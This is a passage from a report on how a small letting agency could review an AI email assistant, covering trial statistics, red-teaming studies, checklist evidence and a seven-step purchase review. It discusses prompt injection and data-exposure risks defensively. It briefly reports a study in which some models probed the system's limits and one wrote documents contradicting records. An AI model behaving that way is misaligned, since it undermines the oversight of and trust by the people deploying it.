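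The manager can improve the odds of finding a serious fault by directly asking for things the assistant should refuse, as four of the requests do. If the assistant gives out the landlord's number in response to one of them, the trial has found a serious fault in minutes. But four refusals out of four are weak evidence of safety, because they are still compatible with the assistant giving in to such requests up to 53% of the time. For severe failures, having the vendor's software block the lookup is better than relying on a clean trial.

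The calculation also assumes that future emails resemble the test emails. The manager chose more awkward emails than arrive in a normal week, so if the test finds no faults, the limit for everyday work is probably slightly below 9.5%. The test gives no limit on faults that only an attacker would trigger.

### Who finds what

The office manager is an expert in lettings but not in AI. Studies of testers suggest that knowledge of the field helps more than knowledge of AI in spotting wrong answers, though few compare the two directly.

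People judging outside their own field miss many errors. In *But it sounded confident*, 115 people read medical advice from a chatbot, some of it wrong. In one chest-pain case, only 41.7% rejected the wrong advice, 27.0% thought it accurate and the rest were neutral. In the case they found easiest, 76.5% rejected the wrong advice. They also raised false alarms, with between 3.5% and 29.6% rejecting correct advice. A letting agent would probably do better on deposits, but might do no better on the law about eviction notices.

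More knowledge doesn't always mean finding more errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator judged the same 70 chatbot answers about drug treatment. The expert found factual errors in 55.7% of them, the beginner in 45.7% and the advanced evaluator in only 32.9%. The expert also found more errors than the others in answers written by physicians. The three agreed poorly about which answers were wrong, so the figures can't show whose judgement was best. They suggest that a second marker is worth having, and notes written beforehand should reduce such disagreement.

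Many lay people have taken part in public red-teaming exercises, in which volunteers try to make an AI system misbehave, but the organisers have published little about what lay people and professionals each found. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise held in autumn 2024 with NIST, the US standards agency. Any adult living in the US could join, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful advice, a travel adviser to make factual errors and a film guide to reveal spoilers. The 30 highest scorers could then test office software at a security conference. Kennedy and colleagues argue that such exercises could help small companies that can't afford their own testing, but they don't report results for lay people and professionals separately. A participant in an exercise that autumn, probably the one at the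 conference, wrote in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the testers' report on the weaknesses they found was never published.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* describes a late-2024 exercise in which 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics and sociology, from nine countries, looked for cultural bias in four models. IMDA told them to write as ordinary users, not attackers. In half a day they collected 1,335 biased answers, 86.1% of them after a single prompt. One successful approach was to ask a flattering question, such as which Chinese city is the richest. Prompts in regional languages produced 69.4% of the biased answers, although the testers' language skills partly explain this. More than 300 members of the public took part online, but the summary doesn't give their results separately.

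These specialists knew about language and culture, not AI security, and found faults by asking ordinary questions. The office manager could do something similar for the agency's tenants, for instance by having a Polish-speaking colleague write two of the emails. People who are often affected by a fault can also be good at finding it. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from stereotyped groups got harmful output in 52 of 82 attempts, in sessions of about 45 minutes. They reported high effort, and one asked to stop early.

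*WeAudit* (2025) cites earlier studies in which users of image generators often found biases that expert auditors had missed, and *Reality Check* (2025) argues that the public finds unplanned uses that experts don't think of. Neither claim covers failures that take technical skill to find. IMDA advises using testers with more technical skill for adversarial work, and a manager who tries a few rude or tricky emails has not tested for prompt injection.

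A mixed team is probably best where a firm can assemble one. For *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 clinicians, students and technical staff. The group's 376 prompts produced inappropriate answers 20.1% of the time. The technical staff could explain why the models failed, and the clinicians knew which answers could hurt a patient. For 81 of the prompts, GPT-3.5, the oldest model, gave an appropriate answer but at least one newer model did not, so a newer model isn't better at everything.

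A test that finds no faults tells you less than one that finds some, whether or not the tester is an expert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that testers often miss faults, particularly when they have limited access or resources. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, found that the wording of the instructions alone changes how often attacks succeed.

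### From a bad result to a decision

The vendor's own tests may be less orderly than the manager's 30 emails. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026, *Results-Actionability Gap*) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models. Twelve began with informal "vibe checks", trying the product and judging it by gut feeling. Seventeen collected feedback from users, and 15 worked with subject specialists. Thirteen tried automated tests, but one called the standard benchmarks "bordering on useless" for the product.

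Vibe checks have some value. One designer ran the same prompt for several fictional characters, scored each reply out of ten in a spreadsheet and compared the totals. Others turned their reactions into written criteria. But most who tried to build a repeatable method hadn't yet succeeded, and some teams launched products without evaluating them at all.

Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning results into improvements, for two main reasons:

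- The feedback was vague. One tester found a training chatbot patronising. The team accepted this but couldn't tell whether to change the instructions, the length of the replies or something else.
- Even a precise score didn't show which part had failed. A bad answer can come from the model, the instructions, the document search or a combination of them, and a team may need a new set of tests to find out which.

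Organisations made this worse. When problems emerged late, teams launched anyway and promised to fix them afterwards. One participant asked whether the company would withdraw the product over bad scores, and nobody answered. van der Maden and colleagues recommend planning the tests along with the product, logging what each change did, and changing one thing at a time. They recruited participants through professional networks and relied on what those participants told them, so the teams they missed may well be less careful.

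The letting agency has an easier decision than the vendor because it doesn't need to know why a draft was wrong. It can refuse to buy the product, leave automatic sending off or disconnect the tenancy records. The manager should decide before the trial which results would lead to each of these choices, because a bad result is most tempting to excuse once staff have started to like the product. If the agency wants a fix, it should send the vendor the exact email, the invented record and the wrong draft. A vague complaint like "It sometimes gets rent dates wrong" would leave the vendor with the same problem as the team with the patronising chatbot.

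### A choice the compliance checks couldn't make

Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, describe how their university chose a model for an assistant to advise applicants. It shortlisted models based on where the data would be stored and whether they met the GDPR, and it preferred models it could run under its own control. In practice, this left European candidates such as Apertus-8B and Mistral-Small-2603. Both met the compliance criteria, but they behaved in almost opposite ways.

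The researchers built folders of realistic working documents for four public services, such as a college assembling its course catalogue. Each folder contained problems, such as a gap in the data or a review awaiting a decision, whose correct solution could be worked out from the records. Ten models worked in the folders, usually with only a vague instruction like "Do what you want." Fixed rules then classified each step and compared the figures in any file a model wrote with the records, so no expert had to judge quality.

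When given vague instructions, the ten models read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When told to write a summary of the files, they produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only half.

Apertus produced something in 90.0% of its open-ended runs, but in 51.7% of them it wrote only boilerplate. Mistral produced something in 3.3%, and often returned a message that it needed an instruction. The university counted files that contradicted the records, attempts to get past the system's limits, and invalid actions as failures, and boilerplate as a drawback. Mistral had almost none of these problems, so the university chose and deployed it.

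Mistral's good record partly reflects how little it did. It produced something in about six of 180 open-ended runs, and even six error-free documents would be consistent with a true error rate of up to 39%. The test also measured how models work through a folder, which is different from answering applicants' questions. The ranking depends on what the buyer counts as failure. When told to see what needed doing, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on one of the known problems in 87% of runs, far more than any other model, but it wrote a file that contradicted the records in 35%. A buyer with staff to check every document might reasonably prefer it.

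Unrequested actions were much rarer than missing work. Only 0.7% of steps tested the system's limits, and most of those were harmless reasoning about blocked software. Kozachek and Srivastava conclude that the more immediate risks are work left undone and documents that contradict the records. Most of the models were small or already old by late 2026, and the folders changed only when the model changed them, so an agent that responds to incoming emails could be more active.

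The researchers have released the test, but the office manager would need technical help to run it, and it tests a model, not a vendor's finished product. The manager can still copy the idea by planting three known problems in the test mailbox: an overdue gas safety check, two records that give different rents for the same flat, and an unanswered complaint. The manager then asks the assistant, as a busy colleague might, to see what needs doing, and compares its reply with the list.

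## Where have short reviews been measured, and did they work?

Researchers don't seem to have measured whether a review like the letting agency's prevents harm from AI products. They have measured short checks in other fields, with mixed results. The UK's basic security scheme covers most of the common faults it was built for, provided firms follow it properly. After hospitals introduced surgical checklists, deaths fell by almost half in one group of eight hospitals but hardly changed in another group of 101. In New York, auditors rechecked documents that a city agency had reviewed and found many more problems.

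### Five controls against common attacks

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in June 2014. It requires an organisation to use firewalls, set up devices securely, limit who can access what, block malicious software, and install security updates. For the basic certificate, the organisation completes an online self-assessment, a board member signs it, and an outside company reviews it. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year.

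The Cyber Essentials list of controls is deliberately short. According to the National Cyber Security Centre's *Cyber Essentials brochure*, the scheme's designers chose one threat, an attack over the internet with publicly known tools, and added a control only if it would make a real difference against that threat, because each addition made the scheme harder and more expensive.

In *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, Such, Ciholas and colleagues tested the five controls on paper. They randomly sampled 200 of the 10,488 software and hardware flaws published in a public database over two years. They studied the systems of four small firms (in finance, scientific services, web development and hospitality) through interviews and reviews of each firm's network setup. Two researchers independently judged which flaws applied to each firm and whether the controls would deal with them. Of the 137 flaws that applied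 to at least one firm, the controls fully dealt with 95 (69.3%), partly dealt with 40 (29.2%) and did nothing about 2 (1.5%).

This is a good result for a cheap scheme, but it describes firms that follow the rules almost perfectly. Nobody attacked the four firms. Such and colleagues assumed the firms would install every update correctly and on time, and left out insiders, targeted attacks and phishing. A later study, *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024), found that the controls stop most attacks at an early stage, but attacks that get further can require other measures, such as back-ups.

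The controls also depend on suppliers. For 38 of the 40 flaws that the controls only partly dealt with, another company had yet to release a fix. Such and colleagues add that cloud services are only as secure as their providers make them. The letting agency's assistant is a cloud service, so the agency could follow all five rules and still have no protection against a fault on the vendor's servers.

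The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), from the UK's science and technology department (DSIT), makes the results sound stronger. It cites a 2015 report by Such's team as showing that the controls mitigate 99% of these flaws. That figure almost certainly includes flaws that were only partly mitigated, since 69.3% were fully mitigated and 29.2% partly, a total of 98.5%.

### What the surveys and insurance claims add

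For the DSIT evaluation, consultants surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held the certificate. They didn't count attacks, which organisations may be reluctant to disclose. Of the current and former holders, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection. But organisations that had never held the certificate were about as confident in their own understanding of security, and the consultants thought they were probably overconfident. The consultants couldn't match the two groups in detail, and they reached certificate holders mainly through the companies that certify them.

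The survey offers some evidence on whether the scheme gives false reassurance. Certificate users rated their concern about falling victim to an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for the other organisations. The checks may have made people more wary, although worried organisations may also be more likely to apply. However, 91% of users said the scheme had made them more confident of being protected.

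Ministers rely more on insurance figures. DSIT quotes an estimate, based on 2022 data, that certified organisations make 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy. By October 2024 the figure had risen to 92%, and the cybersecurity minister said in a speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, that the government could now prove the scheme worked.

The 92% figure doesn't prove that certification reduces claims, because some of the difference probably comes from the kind of organisation that gets certified. If certified organisations are 92% less likely to claim, the others are 12.5 times as likely to, more than twice the ratio for the strongest question in Marsh McLennan's questionnaire data. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reported just over 31,000 certificate holders among more than 5 million eligible organisations, and this minority is probably more careful than the rest.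 Selection may not explain everything, though, since 35% of the users DSIT surveyed said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it.

The insurance may also affect the number of claims. IASME, the company that runs the scheme, says on its page *Cyber Liability Insurance* that cover comes with the certificate if the whole organisation is certified, has a turnover under £20 million and opts in. Small firms may have fewer incidents than large ones, and some may forget that they have the cover. Without details of the comparison group, an outsider can't tell how much either matters.

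The government can't check the figure against actual attacks. In a parliamentary answer in December 2025, a minister said the department had no data on whether certified organisations had reported an incident in the past year (Parallel Parliament, 2025). *Mind the security gap*, a study of the scheme, notes high-profile attacks on certified organisations. The scheme probably reduces common attacks, but nobody has shown by how much.

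### A checklist in the operating theatre

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The surgical team confirms them aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include the patient's identity, the part of the body to operate on, whether antibiotics were given in the previous hour, and a count of needles and sponges.

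*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients at eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania, before and after the hospitals adopted the checklist. Many countries then adopted it, and Ontario began requiring its hospitals to publish how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used the province's health records to compare operations in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist.

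| | Eight hospitals | 101 Ontario hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Cases before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| How the checklist arrived | Local leader, training, feedback on weaknesses | Public reporting; no required team training |
| Evidence that staff did the steps | Records of six steps, all done for 34% of patients before and 57% after | Hospitals' own reports, 98% or more after June 2010 |

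In Ontario, the changes in deaths and complications were not statistically significant. The estimate for deaths is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds to a 3% rise, so a small benefit is possible, but one as large as the first study found is very unlikely. The two studies' results on deaths are closer than they look, because the fall Haynes and colleagues found at the four hospitals in high-income countries, from 0.9% to 0.6%, wasn't significant either. Ontario's records may also have missed complications that the first study's trained data collectors would have found.

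One explanation for the difference is that Ontario's teams ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Leape, of the Harvard School of Public Health, wrote an editorial on the study, and The Hospitalist covered the editorial under the headline *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues mention a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the list for only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Deaths there fell only among patients whose list was complete. Urbach and colleagues think selection explains much of that pattern. Staff may, for instance, have skipped items in the most urgent cases.

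Another explanation is that the first eight hospitals did much more than introduce a checklist. Each had a local leader and support from its managers, and the researchers visited every site. Urbach and colleagues point out that the other studies with large effects combined the checklist with team training or a much wider safety programme. But 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals also reported some special programme or education, and the early adopters, presumably the keenest, did no better than the rest.

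The first study may also have overstated the benefit, because it had no control group and people often do better when they know someone is studying them. Results from individual hospitals suggest that the checklist worked in more than one way. At one hospital, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The list made staff there do a step they had been leaving out. At another hospital, staff already did all six recorded steps for 94% of patients and that rate did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork, awareness of the study or something unrelated must have caused that improvement.

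Later research hasn't settled whether surgical checklists make patients safer. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, notes that a European study linked checklists to lower mortality, but that better hospitals may simply be more likely to use them.

The evidence best fits the view that a checklist helps when it makes people do an important step they would otherwise miss. It also shows that a high completion rate is poor evidence that anyone did the steps. The letting agency has less protection against box-ticking than a hospital, because a surgical team answers aloud in front of colleagues, while the office manager fills in the form alone.

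### Two reviews of the same 32 companies

Studies of outcomes have to be large when harm is rare. Suppose 1% of small firms had a serious incident with an AI product each year and a review halved that rate. Researchers would need about 4,700 firms with the review and 4,700 without it for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Having someone recheck the same cases more thoroughly is much cheaper, and New York provides an example.

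New York City's Local Law 144 covers employers that rely heavily on automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial products. Every year, an independent auditor must compare how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and the employer must post a summary online. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

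The department reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's auditors reported at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). If all 17 are real and include the one the department found, its review caught about 6% of the known problems. If only five are real, including that one, it caught 20%. The true rate could be lower, because the auditors may also have missed some problems.

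Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 possible violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, their data and methods, and whether companies had posted the results properly. Nobody has confirmed them as violations. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and wouldn't commit to investigating all of them, though it fully accepted 10 of the state auditors' 13 recommendations. The law firm DLA Piper and the consultancy where Timko and Schmidt work both sell help with this law and benefit if employers worry about it, but their accounts of the 32 companies agree.

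The department had a formal workbook for these reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but used neither. As in Ontario, having a good list did not ensure that people used it. The state's auditors seem to have found the extra problems mostly in the companies' published documents, which suggests that a careful reader with clear criteria can get much more out of paperwork. An office manager could check whether a company had posted a summary, but would struggle to judge the statistics in it.

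Both reviews looked only at companies that had published an audit. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found 14 audit reports. Some of the other employers may not use such tools, or may not rely on them heavily enough for the law to apply. But the researchers suspected that employers were more likely to publish favourable audits, and a review of published audits can't catch an employer that withholds an unfavourable one.

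### When a short check works

Three conditions seem to matter, although these few cases can't prove it.

A short list works best against faults that are known in advance and change little, such as a sponge left inside a patient. IASME's *The reality of cyber risk* maintains that the five Cyber Essentials controls are as relevant as they were a decade ago. IASME runs the scheme, so it has a reason to defend it, but unpatched software is still a problem.

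People must also be able to see what they are checking. A nurse can count the sponges, and a small firm can look at its own computers, but the firms Such and colleagues studied couldn't inspect their cloud providers.

Finally, someone must be able to stop the work or fix the problem when a check fails. A surgical team can give a missed antibiotic before the first cut. A firm that fails Cyber Essentials can lose a government contract. The New York department can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day, but Timko and Schmidt report that it rarely took enforcement action and didn't check whether companies had fixed their problems.

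None of the three AI failures meets all of these conditions completely:

| Condition | Prompt injection | Retained or exposed data | Model swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and stable | The weakness is, but attackers keep changing the wording | Mostly, though providers revise their terms | Changes are certain to come, but their effects are unknown |
| Visible to the office manager | What the assistant can read, open and send, but not how the model will respond | Written retention terms, but not actual deletion or an open database | Seldom, unless the vendor announces it or quality drops sharply |
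| Possible to stop | Yes, by limiting what the assistant can do | Before purchase, by refusing or connecting fewer records | No; the agency can only restrict the product or leave afterwards |

For prompt injection, the result depends on which fault the reviewer looks for. A list of known attacks would soon be out of date. The combination of properties that Meta's rule warns against meets all three conditions, because it stays the same, the office manager can see it, and the office manager can remove it by switching off automatic sending.

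Data retention meets the conditions best before the agency signs anything. Once tenants' emails are on the vendor's servers, the agency is in the same position as the firms Such and colleagues studied were with their cloud services.

A one-time review is least suited to catching a model swap, because the swap can happen after the review. Cyber Essentials partly addresses this by having certificates expire after a year, and surgical teams repeat their checklist for every patient.

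## What could a minimum viable review cover?

In about a day, the office manager could work out how much damage the assistant could do, what the vendor has promised about tenants' emails, and roughly how often the drafts are wrong. That is enough to decide whether to buy the assistant and which features to leave off. Someone with technical skill should check whether an attack would succeed and whether the vendor's servers are secure, preferably once on behalf of many buyers.

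None of the four existing forms would get the manager that far. The table separates questions whose answers the reviewer can check from those that depend on the vendor's word.

| Form | Prompt injection | Data | Model changes | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICO template | No question, except on security flaws in general | Question; the agency can check its own storage but needs the vendor's word for the rest | No question | No question, except on data quality in general |
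| GovAI Coalition FactSheet | No question | Vendor's word on certificates; no question on retention | Question; vendor's word | Question; vendor's word |
| Texas Bar form | Question; vendor's word | Question; vendor's word | No question | Question on where the output will go, which the firm can check |
| Apple guidelines | No question, only a general duty of security | Apple can check the permission message; developer's word on retention | No question, only a ban on undisclosed features | No question on ordinary mistakes |

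Reviewers can check only answers about their own organisation or about something visible on a screen. None of the forms produces an answer they can check about prompt injection or a change of model. Longer questionnaires cover more, but even the shortest version of HECVAT, the questionnaire universities use to assess vendors, has about 61 questions, according to UpGuard, which sells vendor-assessment software.

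### Seven steps and when to stop

The proposed review has no total score. On the Texas Bar form, a tool can make up for a "no" on prompt injection with yeses elsewhere. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that rates media and technology for families, avoids this problem in its AI ratings by letting a severe harm that happens often enough determine the overall rating. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that averaging would let a product's strengths offset life-or-death failures. The office manager can apply the same principle by giving each step an answer that ends the purchase.

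| Step and question | Evidence that counts | Answer that stops the purchase | Failure addressed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Use: could a mistake seriously hurt someone before a person sees it, or will the product help decide who gets a home, job, loan or service? | A written list of the tasks staff will give it | Yes to either; the product needs a specialist review | All | 30 min |
| 2. Abilities: what does it read, which records can it open, and what can it do without approval? | The settings and connections in a trial account | It reads strangers' text, opens private records and acts outside the firm, and the buyer can't restrict any of these | Prompt injection, exposed data | 1 hour |
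| 3. Data: who gets a copy, for how long, and may anyone train on it? | The contract, the supplier list and the model provider's terms | The vendor won't name the model provider, sets no deletion date or reserves the right to train | Retained or exposed data | 1 hour 15 min |
| 4. Changes: which model does it use, and will the vendor email before changing it or adding abilities? | A contract clause or an email from the vendor | No notice, and no way to leave within a month or so | Model swap | 30 min |
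| 5. Trials: how many of 30 drafts are wrong, and does it give out anything it should refuse? | Drafts marked against notes written beforehand | Four wrong drafts, or one that discloses another person's details | Wrong answers, exposed data | 3 hours 15 min |
| 6. Off switch: who can disconnect it on any working day? | Two named people who have each done it once | Only the vendor can | All, after purchase | 20 min |
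| 7. Reopening: which events mean looking again? | A written list, a date and a named person | Nobody will take the job | Model swap, new connections | 15 min |

The review takes about seven and a half hours, including half an hour to write up the result. The vendor may take days to reply, so the work could spread over a week or two. Steps 1 and 2 come first because they are quick and need little from the vendor. If the product fails there, the manager has spent only a morning on the review. The times are estimates, and nobody has measured how many faults this review would catch.

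Step 1 screens out uses that are too serious for one untrained person to judge. The ICO's *Data protection impact assessments (DPIAs)* explains that a risk can be high because serious harm is possible, even if unlikely. If the assistant were to rank applicants for a flat, the agency should get expert help however good the trial results looked. A product that passes step 1 may still need a DPIA. The ICO lets organisations scale the time they spend on one to the project, and the manager can reuse notes from the other steps.

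In step 2, the manager looks for functions, permissions and autonomy the product doesn't need. The University of Illinois' *Cybersecurity, Large Language Model (LLM) Code Review Discussion Questions* traces damaging actions by AI products to too much of any of the three. The letting agency might cut a calendar connection nobody uses, access to arrears records that routine replies don't need, and automatic sending. HECVAT Pro's *Default AI Permission Restrictions*, a guide to one of HECVAT's questions, compares a properly restricted product to a new employee with a visitor badge instead of master keys.

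In steps 3 and 4, the manager relies on written answers and needs a rule for which ones to accept. Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) includes weak and strong sample answers. A weak one describes the training data as a "massive, diverse dataset curated by OpenAI", which could apply to many products. In a strong one, the vendor admits that its tool might invent policy details in draft emails and lists its safeguards, including mandatory manual review. Any vendor can learn to write strong answers, so the manager should accept an answer only if it contains a name, a date, a number or a definite commitment that someone could later prove false, and the vendor has put it in the contract or an email.

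Some vendors won't answer. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a translation software vendor that told a US public agency its accuracy figure was proprietary. The letting agency can manage without a vendor's figure, because step 5 produces one for its own kind of email.

The limit of four wrong drafts in step 5 is a compromise. An assistant that gets 5% of drafts wrong would reach it in about 6% of trials, so the manager would seldom reject a fairly good product by chance. An assistant that gets 20% wrong would reach the limit in 88% of trials, but one that gets 10% wrong would reach it in only 35%. The limit on disclosures is one because a single leak in so small a trial suggests that leaks are common.

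In step 6, each of the two people should disconnect the assistant through the agency's own email settings, which should work even if the vendor's website is down. CyberSmart's *AI Essentials* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells security services to small firms, cites government advice that an organisation isn't ready to use an AI agent if it can't understand, monitor or contain what the agent does. The post also suggests checking whether the organisation can see and reverse what the system has done.

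The ICO's template has a line for who will keep the assessment under review, but no prompt for what should trigger another review. The agency could list five triggers: the vendor announces a new model, supplier or ability; the agency connects another mailbox or set of records; someone wants to switch on a feature; a wrong message reaches a tenant; or twelve months pass. After most of these, the manager would repeat only the affected steps, which for a model change means the check with 40 saved emails.

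### The letting agency's day

The results here are as invented as the agency, but they are the sort of mixed results a real review might produce.

The manager writes down that the assistant will draft replies about repairs, rent dates and appointments, but won't choose tenants, chase arrears or decide which repairs are urgent. That passes step 1 as long as a person reads every message, because a tenant could report a gas leak by email.

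The trial account shows that the assistant reads the whole mailbox, can open every tenancy record, and can send replies and edit records. The answer to all three questions taken from Meta's rule is therefore yes. When the manager asks, the vendor admits that the assistant can open one tenant's record while reading another's email. But the agency can change the settings to require approval for each reply, block editing and choose which fields to connect. The purchase can go ahead with those restrictions. The vendor also confirms by email that the assistant can't display outside links or images.

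The supplier list names the model provider. The contract rules out training on tenants' emails. The vendor keeps emails for two years unless the customer picks a shorter period, so the manager picks 30 days. The vendor has no zero-retention agreement with the provider, so the provider may keep its own logs for a further period. The manager looks up that period and writes it down.

The vendor promises to email customers about new suppliers and new abilities, but not about every new version of the model. The manager accepts this only because the vendor offers a monthly contract.

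Of the 30 drafts, 27 are right. One invents a rule about pets, one gives the wrong notice period, and one answers a long message about a noisy radiator but doesn't mention the smell of gas reported in the message's last line. The assistant correctly refuses all four requests for information it shouldn't give out. Three wrong drafts is one fewer than the limit, but it is consistent with a true error rate from about 2% to 27%, or between 6 and 80 wrong drafts a week at 300 emails a week.

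The manager decides to buy the assistant, with these settings:

| Feature | Decision | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting replies | On; staff read the tenant's email as well as the draft | Four wrong drafts in a repeat of the trial |
| Sending without approval | Off | The vendor limits lookups to the sender's own record, and a far larger trial finds no serious errors |
| Editing tenancy records | Off | A log of every change and a way to undo it |
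| Phone numbers, arrears and landlords' details | Not connected | The vendor limits lookups to the sender's own record |
| Vendor's stored emails | Deleted after 30 days | A legal reason to keep them longer |
| Contract | Monthly | Notice of every model change |

With these settings, an injected email could still put another tenant's name or rent date into a draft, but staff would have to approve the draft before it left the agency. Approval also makes the product less valuable, because checking 300 drafts a week at one minute each takes five hours. The product may then save the agency little time, and a manager who knows this before signing can still decide not to buy it.

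### What has to go to someone else

Four jobs are beyond the office manager. Testing whether prompt injections work against the product takes someone who knows how to attack such products. Testing the vendor's servers takes similar skills and the vendor's permission. Under step 1, decisions about people's homes, jobs or credit go to a specialist. Any high risk that remains after a DPIA goes to the data protection regulator.

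A letting agency is unlikely to pay for the two technical tests on its own, but many agencies buy the same few products. Suppose a specialist charged £20,000 to test one mailbox assistant. If 400 members of a trade association used that assistant, the association could cover the fee by charging them £50 each. The Dutch assessments of Copilot worked roughly like this. The association would also have more influence over the vendor than any one agency, and it could publish the results. It would have to repeat some tests when the model changed, so a yearly subscription would work better than a single fee.

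Checking a public register takes less work. *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes a Cloud Security Alliance registry where companies publish assessments of their own AI services. First-level assessments still rely on the vendor's word, but a vendor takes a bigger risk by publishing a false answer than by emailing one to a firm of twelve. The GovAI Coalition planned a more useful vendor registry, in which public bodies would report whether they had used a vendor's AI and review it. Letting agents could do something similar by email, since an agent who has used an assistant for six months knows more about its mistakes than a trial of 30 emails can show.

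An independent rating can go further because the vendor doesn't control it. Common Sense Media asks the company for information but completes its assessment even if it gets no reply. Its researchers pose as different teenagers, use accounts with the product's protections for young people switched on where possible, and often repeat a prompt several times. They judge the product against eight principles, including safety and use of data, on a five-level scale from minimal to unacceptable risk. They also set minimum scores on the most dangerous subjects. For example, a product must currently recognise at least 95% of clear statements that a user is in crisis.

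Common Sense Media's ratings cover products used by children, teenagers and schools, so a letting agency won't find its assistant there. The organisation accepts money from some of the companies whose products it rates, although it says it has full editorial control. A rating describes the product as tested, and a model swap can make it out of date. Still, a similar service for office software would suit small firms well, because its testers would examine the finished product with its default settings, which is what a small firm buys.

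Buyers of testing may find it hard to tell which testers are competent. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counted more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market in 2024, but independent assessors made up a fairly small part of it. techUK's *Department for Science, Technology and Innovation launches Trusted third-party AI Assurance Roadmap* reported the government's view that the quality of these companies' services was unclear. In June 2026 the government launched a consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing, to build trust in the field, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026). Singapore planned to start accrediting AI testing firms by the third quarter of 2026, as EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reported in May. Accreditation would help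 a trade association choose a tester, but it wouldn't make testing affordable for a single small firm.

### Help aimed at small firms in 2026

Small British firms can get help to buy an AI product more easily than help to check one, because most of the new support is for adopting AI or for ordinary security. The government announced a 75% discount on Cyber Essentials for small and medium-sized firms on 3 November (DCMS, *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands*, 2026), and discounts of up to 95% on digital and AI tools, with free training, from 17 technology and finance companies on 1 December (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses*, 2026).

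The government consulted on an AI self-assessment tool, AI Management Essentials, from November 2024 to January 2025, but announced in February 2026 that it wouldn't publish it. DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026) reports that most of the 65 respondents liked the idea, but some thought small firms would struggle with the technical terms. Firms that buy AI as a service also couldn't answer questions about training data and bias, because they can't see inside their vendors' systems. The tool assessed how an organisation manages AI, not the AI products. The government now plans simpler guidance for small firms.

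In July 2026 the Federation of Small Businesses called for a government-backed certificate named Responsible AI Essentials, according to Caterer Licensee's *Burnham Government's AI Reset Must Build Trust in AI Among Small Firms*. In CyberSmart's sketch of how it could work, requirements would depend on what a firm's AI can do, with few for a writing assistant that has no sensitive data and many more for an agent that changes business records. An independent assessor would review selected evidence, and only the riskiest systems would need technical testing. CyberSmart would probably benefit from a new certificate, but it also points out the main difficulty, that only 3% of small businesses held the existing Cyber Essentials certificate in 2025, partly because of cost and time.

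In November, Manchester Metropolitan University's *New charter helps SMEs to adopt AI responsibly* (2026) announced a free charter that offers businesses practical support in managing AI risks. Such a charter could help the agency with steps 1, 6 and 7, which are about its own organisation. The agency would still need a tester to find out what a particular assistant does with a hostile email.

### Fitting the result on one page

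The manager should put the result on a single page, because colleagues are more likely to read it and some evidence suggests they would use it better. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared a short card about an AI system with a full impact assessment report containing the same kinds of information. The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public.

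Each participant used the card for one invented system and the report for another. One system was a supermarket checkout that recognises faces, and the other was a car park camera that reads number plates. The participants then wrote an email for or against the system. Members of the public wrote to the company using the system, either to thank it or to ask it to remove the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document each writer had used.

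| Group | Score with report | Score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
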